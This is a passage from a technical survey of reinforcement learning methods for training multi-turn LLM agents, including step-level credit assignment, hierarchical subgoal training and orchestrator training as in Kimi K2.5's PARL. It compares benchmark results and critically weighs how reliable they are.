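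Zhang traces hierarchical training of this kind for language agents to *ArCHer*, from early 2024. ArCHer trains a critic to estimate the value of complete messages, then uses those estimates to train the choice of tokens within each message.

#### Giving the critic more information

*SWEET-RL* (2025) gives the critic information that the agent never sees, which is possible because the critic is only needed during training. For the database agent, the critic could use the hidden tests or an engineer's finished migration to predict early on that a script that keeps local times will fail. On ColBench, a set of programming and web design tasks that an agent completes in conversation, success and win rates were 6 percentage points higher than with the best competing methods. The method also helps with Zhang's problem of hidden causes if the extra information covers them.

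#### One value for each turn

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* that predicting a value at every token, as PPO's critic normally does, is harder in multi-turn tasks. The state changes by one token at a time within a response but by a whole block of tool output between responses, and the critic fits neither kind of change well. Turn-PPO treats the whole response as one action and reads the critic's value at the end of the preceding message. It requires the same amount of computation as PPO with token values.

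*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes to marked squares and can't pull them back after a bad push. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a reward mainly for solving the puzzle, GRPO succeeded 28.7% of the time, PPO with token values 35.4%, GiGPO 63.8% and Turn-PPO 78.1%. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 38.1% with GRPO, 40.2% with GiGPO and 50.7% with Turn-PPO.

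Their own method, VETTA, uses both a turn value and token values. Adding the two kinds of advantage directly would count the overall quality of the response twice, so VETTA first subtracts the average token advantage in the response:

A = A_turn + α(A_token − mean of A_token in the response)

If a turn's advantage is 0.2 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, then with α = 1 the tokens get 0.4, 0 and 0.2. Their average is still 0.2, so only how the turn's credit is divided among the tokens changes.

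On WebShop, the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 72.8% of the time with this rule and 55.0% when the advantages were added directly. A simpler version that used only turn values in both the critic and the update reached 68.0%, so most of the benefit was available without token values. VETTA reached 84.9% on Sokoban, 6.8 points above Turn-PPO, and 52.2% on ScienceWorld, where its lead was only 1.5 points.

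VETTA's larger contribution may be a critic that needs less compute. Chen and colleagues built the critic from only the first two of the model's 28 layers, rather than making it as large as the model. On ALFWorld, this cut the critic's time per training step from 152 seconds to 20, and its share of the step's time from 25.6% to 3.8%. Success rates were higher with the two-layer critic than with the 28-layer one on both ALFWorld and WebShop.

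### Comparing rollouts between milestones

BEACON, Wang and colleagues' method, divides each rollout at its milestones. A milestone is a change in the environment that a program can detect, such as picking up the right object. If the agent reaches milestone k at turn tₖ, each earlier turn t in that segment earns

rₜ = R_m · 0.95^(tₖ − t)

where R_m is the reward for a milestone. Turns after the last milestone earn nothing. BEACON then subtracts the average reward per turn in the same segment, counting only rollouts that reached the milestone, and adds the result to GRPO's advantage for the whole rollout.

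If the schema map and the copied rows are the milestones in the earlier example of four database attempts, and R_m = 1, looking at sample rows earns 0.95² = 0.90. The average for the three rollouts that copied every row is 0.74, so the step gets a segment advantage of +0.17. This method works even if the whole-task reward is pass or fail. Whether the segment advantage outweighs the blame for the failed tests depends on how large the builder makes R_m.

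The reward depends only on how close a turn was to the milestone, so a useless command just before the rows are copied gets a larger reward than the turn ten turns earlier in which the agent found the crucial bug. This did little harm in Wang and colleagues' tests. On ALFWorld, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 91.4% with the decay of 0.95, 81.2% when only the milestone turn was rewarded, and 71.8% when every turn in the segment got the same reward.

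Cutting rollouts at real milestones also matters. With five random cut points per rollout, the score was 74.2%, barely above GRPO's 72.8%. When the detector missed half of the true milestones, the score was still 82.8%.

In the most important test, the agent was trained on the segments alone, without the comparison of whole rollouts. Success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%, about 50 points below plain GRPO. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent learned actions that reached the next milestone but led to failure later. On WebShop, the same change lowered success only from 75.6% to 67.9%, because each milestone in that task brings the agent closer to the right purchase. A builder can't be sure in advance which kind of task they have, so keeping the whole-rollout comparison is safer.

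BEACON assumes that how a rollout reached a milestone matters little afterward. The segment comparison therefore doesn't distinguish a migration script that keeps local times from one that converts them, since both copy every row.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The table shows success rates on the two benchmarks that most of this work uses. All the models are versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models released in 2024.

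| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| ProxMO | 90.6% | 94.5% | 67.1% | 76.5% |
| VETTA | 91.9% | 95.5% | 73.8% | 76.0% |
| BEACON | 91.4% | 94.5% | 75.6% | 79.7% |

All four of the finer methods beat GRPO by a wide margin, but their ranking relative to each other means little. Chen and colleagues took several baseline scores from the GiGPO paper instead of training those agents again, and the BEACON paper's GRPO scores on these benchmarks are identical to those in the GiGPO paper. For WebShop, Wang and colleagues compared BEACON with the weaker of GiGPO's two versions, which scored 65.0% with the smaller model, while the other scored 67.4%. They trained with a single random seed. Chen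 and colleagues report three seeds, but only for generating answers from one trained model, so their results don't show how much a second training run would differ.

The same method can have very different success rates on the same benchmark. With a 7-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld, GRPO succeeded 49.1% of the time in Wang and colleagues' tests and 38.1% in Chen and colleagues'. That 11-point gap is as large as many of the reported improvements.

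The tasks are also short. BEACON's rollouts had at most 30 steps on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop. Wang and colleagues report that BEACON helps most on "long" ALFWorld tasks, where it scored 92.9% compared with GRPO's 53.5%. Both scores match those for a single type of chore, finding two objects and putting them in place. These tasks are far shorter than a 300-step terminal task. In each case, the agent was also trained and tested in the same kind of environment.

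### What multi-turn training improves

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines more than success rates and uses newer models and other tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a grid while avoiding its holes. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees which tests fail and tries again. BFCL tests the use of software tools, and InterCode-SQL tests database queries. The scores below give Qwen3-8B's chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

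| Training | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT | BFCL | InterCode-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 56.8% | 37.8% | 40.8% |
| GRPO | 78.0% | 66.5% | 45.0% | 49.4% |
| GiGPO | 71.5% | 58.7% | 43.5% | 45.6% |
| PPO, token values | 85.0% | 64.8% | 48.0% | 45.0% |

GiGPO did worse than GRPO on all four tasks, though it had beaten GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the two methods were close on three tasks, and GiGPO was 4 points ahead on FrozenLake. In the version that Zhu and colleagues describe, two states match only if the agent also has the same number of turns left. This makes matches rarer and may have weakened the method. PPO was best on two tasks and behind GRPO on the other two.

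#### Success with fewer turns

The benefit of training depended on how many turns the agent had. With a quarter of the usual turns, the GRPO agent did worse than the untrained model on every task. On DeepCoder-MT, it scored 31.5%, while the untrained model scored 42.8%. Some tasks can't be solved in so few turns, but both models scored well below what was possible.

#### The quality of single steps

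Zhu and colleagues then put the GRPO-trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-4B in the same states and sampled 16 next actions from each. For FrozenLake, they calculated each action's exact value, assuming perfect play afterwards. For DeepCoder-MT, they counted how many tests the next program passed. The trained model chose better actions than the untrained one in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake states and 46.8% of the DeepCoder-MT states. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole tasks rose by 0.33 while the score for single steps fell by 0.10.

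The trained model was better than the untrained model at recovering from mistakes. When the researchers inserted an error just before the state, it chose the better action in about two thirds of cases on both tasks. When it continued from such errors on DeepCoder-MT, it solved 38.5% of problems, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model. Its advantage also grew towards the end of a rollout.

These measures of a good step differ slightly from the goal of training. A program that fails most of its tests may still reveal what is wrong, and an action that is risky under perfect play may suit an agent that recovers well. But an agent that relies on correcting its mistakes is a poor choice for moving a database, because a deleted table may be impossible to restore.

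Finer-grained credit improved single steps only where the credit was reliable. GiGPO produced better single steps than the untrained model on FrozenLake, where states repeat often, and helped when few turns were available, but it did neither on DeepCoder-MT. Rewards from a strong judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, didn't help consistently either.

Zhu and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy called BudgetMix. They kept the reward but varied the number of turns allowed during training and told the agent how many it had left. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this raised GRPO's score on DeepCoder-MT from 31.5% to 45.5% when the agent had a quarter of the turns, and left it about the same when the agent had all of them. Under a tight limit, the agent has no time to repair a bad early step, so the outcome reward becomes more informative about that step.

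### When finer credit is worth its cost

Matching states takes almost no compute, so whether to use GiGPO depends on how often states repeat. The builder can check this before training by counting how many states in old rollouts occur in at least two attempts at the same task. If most do, as in ALFWorld, GiGPO is a good first choice. If only the first few commands match, there is little to gain, and the results with Qwen3-8B suggest that GiGPO may do worse than GRPO.

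Turn rewards make sense when there is already a reliable check that takes little compute, such as whether a search returned the right document. MT-GRPO's tree of rollouts is practical for two or three turns. For longer tasks, a critic can use the same rewards with a fraction of the compute.

A critic is most useful when states rarely repeat and a single mistake can ruin the task, as in Sokoban. It needs enough rollouts to learn from, and it can mislead the agent while it is still inaccurate. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a full-size critic took about a quarter of each training step, but a two-layer one took only about 4%, so much of the old argument against PPO no longer applies. If the builder has reference solutions or hidden tests, the critic should take them as input.

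An engineer has to write the milestone detectors, which is worthwhile when the stages are already clear and a program can recognise them. For the database agent, the schema map and the copied rows meet these conditions. Milestones are less suitable within the stage of updating callers, where one difficult caller may take twenty turns without visible progress, so a critic would be better there. In both cases, it makes sense to try GRPO with varied turn limits first, since it needs no extra rollouts and some of the improvement may not require finer credit.

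## Training one model to set subgoals and carry them out

An agent that spends ten turns updating callers has made one choice about what to work on and ten about how to do it. GRPO and the finer-grained methods built on it score only the turns. If the agent also writes down its current subgoal, training can score the choice of subgoal separately from the turns, even when one model produces both.

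### HiPER, turn by turn

At every turn, HiPER's model writes a keep-or-switch decision, a subgoal and an action. Peng and colleagues express the probability of these three choices as a product:

π(q, o, a | s, o′) = π(q | s, o′) · π(o | s)^q · π(a | s, o)

Here s is the state, o′ is the previous subgoal, o is the current subgoal, and a is the action. The decision q is 1 when the model switches subgoals and 0 when it keeps the previous one. When q is 0, the middle factor equals 1 because the model copies the previous subgoal. One model produces all three factors, which correspond to three parts of its output.

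Each part gets its own advantage, and a critic with two outputs supplies the baselines. V_high(s) is the expected reward when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal in state s. V_low(s, o) is the expected reward when it is working on subgoal o.

- **Action:** δ = r + γV_next − V_low(s, o). V_next is V_low at the next turn, or V_high if the subgoal ends there.
- **Subgoal:** δ = R + γᵏV_high(s_end) − V_high(s_start). This treats all k turns spent on the subgoal as one step, and R is the discounted reward collected during them.
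- **Switch:** A = (q − β)(V_high(s) − V_low(s, o′)), where β is the model's probability of switching.

For both actions and subgoals, HiPER then adds a discounted share of the next advantage, as PPO does. The sum for an action stops when its subgoal ends, while the sum for a subgoal runs to the end of the attempt.

#### A seven-turn example

In one agent attempt published by Peng and colleagues, the agent has to put a clean knife on a side table. The critic's estimates below are invented, and the example uses a reward of 1 for success, γ = 1 and λ = 0.95.

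| Turn | Subgoal | Action | V_low | Action advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switch: find a knife | Go to dining table 3 | 0.52 | +0.17 |
| 2 | Keep | Go to dining table 2 | 0.45 | +0.25 |
| 3 | Keep | Take the knife | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 4 | Switch: clean the knife | Go to the sink | 0.72 | +0.18 |
| 5 | Keep | Clean the knife | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 6 | Switch: put it on the side table | Go to the side table | 0.92 | +0.08 |
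| 7 | Keep | Put down the knife | 0.96 | +0.04 |

Suppose V_high is 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 at the three switches. Taking the knife ends the first subgoal, so that turn's advantage is 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05. The previous turn's advantage is (0.65 − 0.45) + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.25. The three subgoals have advantages of 0.48, 0.30 and 0.10.

At turn 4, the agent already holds the knife, so continuing to look for one might be worth only 0.40. If the agent's probability of switching was 0.6, the decision to switch receives (1 − 0.6) × (0.70 − 0.40) = +0.12. A decision to keep looking would have received −0.18.

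If the agent puts the knife in the wrong place at turn 7 and fails, the last two actions get advantages of −0.87 and −0.96. The first five keep the advantages in the table because their sums stopped at V_high. The subgoals' sums don't stop there, so the subgoals get −0.42, −0.66 and −0.90.

V_high therefore serves the same purpose as the pseudo-rewards in the two-door example, except that the critic learns its values. Suppose the critic gives the same value to a migration script that wrongly keeps local times and one that converts them. When the test suite fails, the actions that wrote the wrong script lose no credit until the critic has learned that keeping local times leads to failure.

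Peng and colleagues prove that, with exact value estimates, HiPER's action advantages vary no more than those of a method without subgoals. In practice, the estimates come from a learned critic and are less reliable. When the researchers gave a 1.5-billion-parameter agent a critic with 0.5 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, its success rate on ALFWorld fell from 95.3% to 87.5% overall and from 91.3% to 39.3% on tasks with two objects. There is little other experience with learned estimates in training language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all current methods assign credit from final results instead.

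### Writing the whole plan first

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *HiMAC*, have the model write a full list of subgoals before it acts. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of plans for one task and makes one attempt with each, always taking its most likely action.
2. GRPO compares the results and updates the model only on the text of the plans.
3. The model makes a group of attempts with the plan that scored best.
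4. GRPO compares these attempts and updates the model only on the actions.

Every attempt in step 3 follows the same plan, so differences in reward must come from how well the model carried it out. Updating in turns also means that each role changes less while the other is being trained. The planner and executor share the same weights, though, so training on plans still changes how the model acts. The method also keeps GRPO's main weakness. If every plan fails, step 2 provides no training signal, and the choice of the best plan is arbitrary.

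Jin and colleagues tested alternating updates between the two roles with a 7-billion-parameter model. Updating both roles at once lowered success from 92.1% to 85.3% on ALFWorld and from 84.1% to 74.8% on WebShop. Without alternating updates, the hierarchy had no advantage over GiGPO, which has no subgoals and scored 90.2% and 75.2%.

The executor decides when it has finished a subgoal. Giving it a fixed number of steps per subgoal instead lowered scores by about four points on each benchmark. If the executor exceeds its limit, the attempt ends with a penalty, and the model can't revise the plan. This approach suits shopping, where the instructions list what to buy, better than moving a database, where much of the plan depends on what the agent finds in the schema.

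### Planning the next subtask from a progress note

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as planner, executor and note-keeper. The planner writes the next subtask only after the previous one ends. The executor receives its subtask, the latest observation and a short progress note, but not the full history.

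In one example, an agent has to boil water but finds that the stove is broken. The note records this, and the planner then sends the agent to a foundry to heat the water. A database agent's note could also record the time format, but if it doesn't, the planner has no other record of how the script was written.

Training starts with expert demonstrations. Rules and another language model, DeepSeek, divide them into subtasks and add progress notes, and the agent learns to imitate the result. It then learns by offline reinforcement learning, using a fixed set of recorded attempts, about a third from experts and two thirds from the agent itself. The executor gets a reward of 1 for finishing a subtask, while the planner gets whatever reward the environment gave during that subtask.

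Short inputs save time only in longer attempts. At step 10, the agent took 1.6 seconds per step, compared with 1.4 for an ordinary agent that reads its whole history. At step 40, the agent still took 1.6 seconds, while the ordinary agent took 1.9.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Zhen and colleagues' agent succeeded on 97.8% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. GLIDER, an earlier hierarchical method, reached 75.4%, and ETO, which has no hierarchy and learns from pairs of successful and failed attempts, reached 64.2%. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, Zhen and colleagues' agent had an average score of 77.8, compared with 68.3 for GLIDER and 52.3 for ETO. They did not compare their method with GRPO or PPO.

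Their agent also beat the baselines after imitation alone, so its lead didn't depend on reinforcement learning. A better test of the hierarchy is a version trained on the same step-level data but without subtasks. It scored lower than the full agent on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, as did versions without the notes or without reinforcement learning.

### How much the hierarchy adds

The next table compares HiPER and HiMAC with three methods from the previous section that don't have the model set subgoals. The scores are success rates for Qwen2.5 models.

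| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| VETTA | 91.9% | 95.5% | 73.8% | 76.0% |
| BEACON | 91.4% | 94.5% | 75.6% | 79.7% |
| HiPER | 95.3% | 97.4% | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| HiMAC | 89.9% | 92.1% | 83.4% | 84.1% |

Both hierarchical methods, HiPER and HiMAC, beat GiGPO, the strongest baseline in their own papers. Compared with VETTA and BEACON, HiPER leads in three columns, while HiMAC leads only on WebShop. The WebShop scores of HiPER's smaller model varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9 points across three training runs.

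These comparisons don't show whether the training method or the prompt caused the difference, since asking a model to write a subgoal at each turn could help by itself. Peng and colleagues therefore also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld using the other methods with HiPER's prompt.

| Training | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
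| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

The prompt raised PPO's score by 13 points and GiGPO's by about 4, which cut HiPER's lead over GiGPO from 8.6 points to 4.2. On tasks with two objects, where subgoals should matter most, GiGPO with this prompt scored 92.9%, compared with 91.3% for HiPER.

Unlike the other methods, HiPER also subtracts 0.3 from the agent's reward for each turn on which it keeps its subgoal, compared with a reward of 10 for success. This penalty should stop the agent from keeping one subgoal for the whole attempt, though it may also encourage the agent to finish in fewer turns. Without the penalty, HiPER scored 76.6%, below PPO with the same prompt, so separate advantages for subgoals and actions were not enough to improve on PPO in this test.

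HiMAC's ablation provides less evidence about the prompt's effect because the version without a hierarchy removes both the written plan and the separate credit. That version has exactly the same scores as the ordinary GRPO baseline. Jin and colleagues don't test a version that writes a plan but trains on the whole attempt at once.

HiPER may need fewer updates than PPO and GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it passed 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 updates, while PPO and GRPO took about 140. HiMAC reached 75% after about 110 iterations, compared with 115 for GiGPO and 150 for GRPO. But each HiMAC iteration runs two groups of attempts, one for plans and one for actions, so HiMAC may not need fewer attempts in total.

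### When subgoals are too short, too long or ignored

Without the penalty for keeping subgoals, a hierarchy can also fail in the opposite way. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues had turned this penalty off in their 0.6-billion-parameter version of HiPER, where subgoals often lasted a single turn.

STAC, an October 2026 method, changes only the advantage of the keep-or-switch decision. It subtracts 0.1 when the model drops a subgoal after one turn or keeps one that has already lasted eight turns or more. The eight-turn threshold comes from dividing the 50-turn limit by the average number of subgoals in solved tasks, which gave about nine on ALFWorld, and rounding down. HiPER's penalty is instead part of the reward, so it also affects the critic's targets.

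With the same small model, STAC raised success from 83.3% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 61.4% to 69.3% on WebShop. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, success rose from 28.6% to 52.1% on ALFWorld and from 1.8% to 17.6% on WebShop. These figures use the best checkpoint from each run. Most of the first model's gain on ALFWorld came from the penalty for switching subgoals too early, which raised success to 89.2% by itself. The penalty for keeping a subgoal too long raised it to only 84.1% by itself. With three runs per version, the difference between 89.2% and STAC's 91.4% could be chance.

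Longer subgoals aren't always better. When Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues raised both penalties to 0.4, the model dropped a subgoal after one turn on only 2.2% of turns, but its success rate fell to 87.5%. They did not test whether simply forbidding a switch after one turn would work as well as STAC.

The HiPER agent beat GiGPO by 24 points on ALFWorld, but it averaged only 1.7 turns per subgoal, so most of that lead can't have come from using subgoals to coordinate long stretches of work. The critic or the extra planning text seems a more likely explanation.

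A builder can look for each fault in the training logs:

| Fault | What the logs show |
|---|---|
| Switching at every turn | Subgoals last about one turn on average, and many are rewordings of the one before |
| Never switching | Most attempts have a single subgoal, which stays in place after the agent has reached it |
| Ignoring the subgoal | The agent takes the same actions when the builder replaces the subgoal with a different one |
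| Broken format | A falling share of turns contains a readable decision to keep or switch |

The success rate may not reveal any of these. One of the HiPER runs ended with 81.2% success, although only 1.6% of its outputs had a valid format. Reading some of the subgoals also helps, because counts can mislead. In a shopping attempt that Peng and colleagues published, the agent switched subgoals after opening a product page, but the new subgoal was the old one with the colour moved to the front. Both subgoals restated almost the whole task, so the attempt had no real division into subtasks.

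An executor that ignores its subgoals is harder to detect, because it may still complete the task. The builder can restore a saved state from the database move and give the agent two different subgoals, such as "check the copied rows" and "update the next caller". If the agent takes the same action in both cases, the subgoal has little influence there. Repeating this test over a few hundred states would show how common the problem is. The main success rates don't measure this directly. In HiMAC, training the executor on a random plan from the group instead of the best one lowered performance by only about 2.5 points. The plans may have been similar, or the executor may have relied little on them.

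### Planning without an explicit hierarchy

A model might learn to plan without any of this structure. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied how models change as they train on mathematics and visual reasoning. Many models first became more reliable at procedures such as calculation. Later gains came with more varied planning moves, such as trying another approach or going back to check a condition. The first phase was short or absent in some stronger models.

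To identify planning, the researchers took phrases of three to five words from correct solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. A word counts as a planning token if it belongs to one of these phrases. Their method, HICRA, then changes GRPO's advantage A for those tokens:

A_planning = A + 0.2 × |A|

If a successful answer has an advantage of +1, its planning tokens get +1.2, and if a failed answer has an advantage of −1, its planning tokens get −0.8. All other tokens keep the original advantage. Training therefore reinforces successful plans more strongly, and it does less to deter the model from trying new ones because failed plans are penalized less.

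With a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen3 model, HICRA scored 73.1% on the 2024 AIME problems and 65.1% on the 2025 ones, compared with 68.5% and 60.0% for GRPO. The gains were less consistent with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where HICRA did slightly worse than GRPO on two of six benchmarks.

The evidence that planning drives the later gains is weaker than the evidence that HICRA helps. A greater variety of planning phrases doesn't mean the plans are better, and it could result from longer answers. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the errors in failed answers, and planning errors fell more than other errors during training. This supports their account, though it depends on whether GPT-4o classified the errors correctly.

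The finding makes an explicit hierarchy seem less necessary for agents. Peng and colleagues noticed that agents without written subgoals already worked on one subgoal at a time in their successful attempts. But a mathematics answer is a single response, with no tools that fail or files that change along the way, so the two phases may not occur in the same order in agent tasks. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model to repair its programs over several turns, its score for whole tasks rose while the quality of its single steps fell.

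Zhang argues that the distinction between planning and routine work matters even more for agents than for mathematics. HiPER's comparison of prompts is the closest test of this claim so far. With PPO, adding written subgoals raised success by 13 points, which suggests that PPO had not already taught the model to plan equally well without them. The same change did not raise success with GRPO, so the benefit depends on the training algorithm.

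For the database agent, a sensible first experiment is to add written subgoals to the builder's best existing method without changing how that method assigns credit. If the success rate rises and the subgoals last several turns, the builder can then test whether separate advantages raise it further. If the model already handles SQL and code edits reliably, Wang and colleagues' results suggest focusing the training on planning, and the builder may not need to train execution at all.

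## Training an orchestrator while its subagents stay fixed

HiPER and HiMAC use one model both to set subgoals and to carry them out. Another approach is to have an orchestrator plan and separate subagents do the work, and to train only the orchestrator. For the orchestrator, delegating a subtask is an action, and the subagent's answer is the next observation. Everything the subagent does in between, perhaps 60 commands, is part of the environment.

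*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) limits the orchestrator to two actions, delegating a subtask or finishing with a final answer. To delegate, the orchestrator specifies an instruction, context, a set of tools and the model that will do the work. The subagent returns a short summary, any files it produced and any error messages. In the database move, the orchestrator might send a cheap model the instruction "update the callers in the billing folder", along with the new column names and permission to edit files.

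Sutton and colleagues' proof requires that the options do not change. A frozen subagent meets this condition because it is much like a fixed option.

### What the orchestrator decides

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, divides orchestration into five decisions: when to start a subagent, which subagent to give the work to, what to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. The database orchestrator might map a small schema itself but delegate the 40 callers. It could send the difficult callers to a stronger model and tell every subagent which time format the new database uses. When the edits come back, it has to notice if two subagents changed the same helper function in different ways, then decide whether to run one more check or stop. Among the 84 works Zhang collected up to May 2026, none explicitly used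 reinforcement learning to train the decision to stop.

Ruan and colleagues compared three kinds of context for subagents on 50 tasks from GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches and work with files. The subagents received only an instruction, the orchestrator's whole history, or a selection made by the orchestrator. The reported success rates are 86%, 84% and 96%, but the scores for the three difficulty levels only fit 42, 42 and 46 successes, or 84%, 84% and 92%. Selecting the context therefore gained about four tasks out of 50, which is encouraging but could partly be luck.

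### Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the best-known example of this kind of training. Its method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), trains an orchestrator to start subagents that work in parallel. According to Kimi's launch post, the resulting "agent swarm" can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls on one task.

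The subagents are frozen earlier versions of the model. PARL compares the rewards of attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. It updates the model only on the orchestrator's text, which shortens the sequence of decisions that training has to assign credit to. In Kimi's tests on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100.

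The Kimi team froze the subagents partly because the final result is a poor measure of each subagent's work, since one subagent's mistake would count against all the others. The team also wanted to avoid the instability of training the orchestrator and subagents together, when each has to adapt to changes in the other. To save compute, the team began with small subagents and later switched to larger ones. That switch changes the orchestrator's environment once, whereas training the subagents would change it after every update.

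Credit assignment is still inexact when the subagents are frozen. The orchestrator can write a perfect instruction and get a negative advantage because a subagent made a mistake. Over many attempts, though, it can learn which instructions these particular subagents tend to carry out successfully.

#### The reward

PARL's reward has three parts:

r_PARL = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The performance reward, r_perf, measures the result of the whole task. The other two rewards address problems that can arise when an orchestrator learns to work in parallel.

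In serial collapse, the orchestrator stops delegating in parallel and does the job as a single agent. This can happen because an untrained orchestrator delegates badly, so it succeeds more often when it works alone. Training on the final result then makes delegation rarer, and the orchestrator gets too little practice to improve at it. The reward for starting subagents, r_parallel, keeps the orchestrator delegating while it learns.

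But an orchestrator can collect that reward by starting many subagents without dividing the task usefully. *Kimi K2.5* calls this spurious parallelism. The third term, r_finish, is the share of subtasks that the subagents complete, so the orchestrator earns less when it gives them impossible or meaningless instructions.

Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ both start at 0.2, and r_parallel is 1 if the orchestrator uses several subagents at once. These numbers are invented because the main text of *Kimi K2.5* doesn't give the real ones.

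| Attempt at updating the callers | r_parallel | r_finish | r_perf | Early reward | Late reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator does everything itself, tests pass | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Four subagents share the callers, all finish, tests pass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 1 |
| Four subagents share the callers, three finish, tests fail | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Twenty subagents get vague instructions, none finishes, tests fail | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

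Early in training, a successful split earns more than a successful solo attempt, and a sensible split that fails earns more than a pointless one. But r_finish also rewards pointless subtasks that are easy to finish. If the orchestrator told 20 subagents to count the lines in one file each, and then failed the task, it would earn 0.40, more than the sensible split that fell one subagent short.

The Kimi team lowers both weights to zero during training, so that the final policy optimises the result of the whole task. Permanent bonuses could change which policy is best, as with the plain bonus for updating a caller and undoing the change. Once the weights reach zero, the solo attempt and the successful split earn the same, as the last column shows, so parallel work needs another incentive. PARL provides it by limiting critical steps.

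#### Critical steps

Critical steps measure how long a task takes when some of the work runs in parallel. The orchestrator works in stages, and in each stage it either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents. The number of critical steps is

Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

where S_main,t is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i,t is the number that subagent i takes. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts.

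Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage takes 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps. If the orchestrator splits the longest subtask into two of 15 steps, the stage takes 16 critical steps, though the subagents still take 52 steps in total.

| Change to the plan | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 53 |
| Split the 10-step subtask into two of 5 | 31 | 53 |
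| Split the 30-step subtask into two of 15 | 16 | 53 |
| Same split, but both halves need 5 extra steps to read the same code | 21 | 63 |
| Same split, but one half needs the other's result | 32 | 54 |

In the last row, the orchestrator has to run the two halves in separate stages, so the split makes the task slightly slower. Training an orchestrator under a limit on critical steps encourages it to find the longest subtask and check whether that subtask's parts depend on each other. The limit does little to discourage repeated reading, because critical steps measure waiting time and not total compute.

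The Kimi team also chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts didn't include instructions to work in parallel. During training, the orchestrator's accuracy and the average number of parallel subagents both rose.

#### Results

On WideSearch, where an agent fills in a table with facts from many websites, the swarm's item-level F1 was 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for K2.5 working alone. Item-level F1 combines the share of required entries the agent found with the share of its entries that were correct. The swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. As the target F1 increased from 30% to 70%, the single agent's running time rose from 1.8 to over 7 units, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6.

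The gains were larger on two other benchmarks. K2.5's score rose from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp, and from 41.6% to 58.3% on an internal set of very large tasks that the team designed for parallel work.

Most of the improvement on BrowseComp may come from giving the model more room in its context. When K2.5 worked alone but discarded its history whenever the context filled up, it scored 74.9%. The swarm scored only 3.5 points higher than this simpler method, although it also needed fewer critical steps.

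The main text of *Kimi K2.5* doesn't give the weights on the extra reward terms, the schedule for lowering those weights, or the total number of tokens the swarm used. It also doesn't test the reward without each extra term. Most importantly, it compares a trained swarm with a single agent. A comparison with an untrained orchestrator using the same subagents would show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from having more agents.

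#### Later Kimi models

Moonshot kept this design for its next model. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* page compares it to training only the coach while the players stay the same. Zhang says the new limits are 300 subagents and 4,000 steps.

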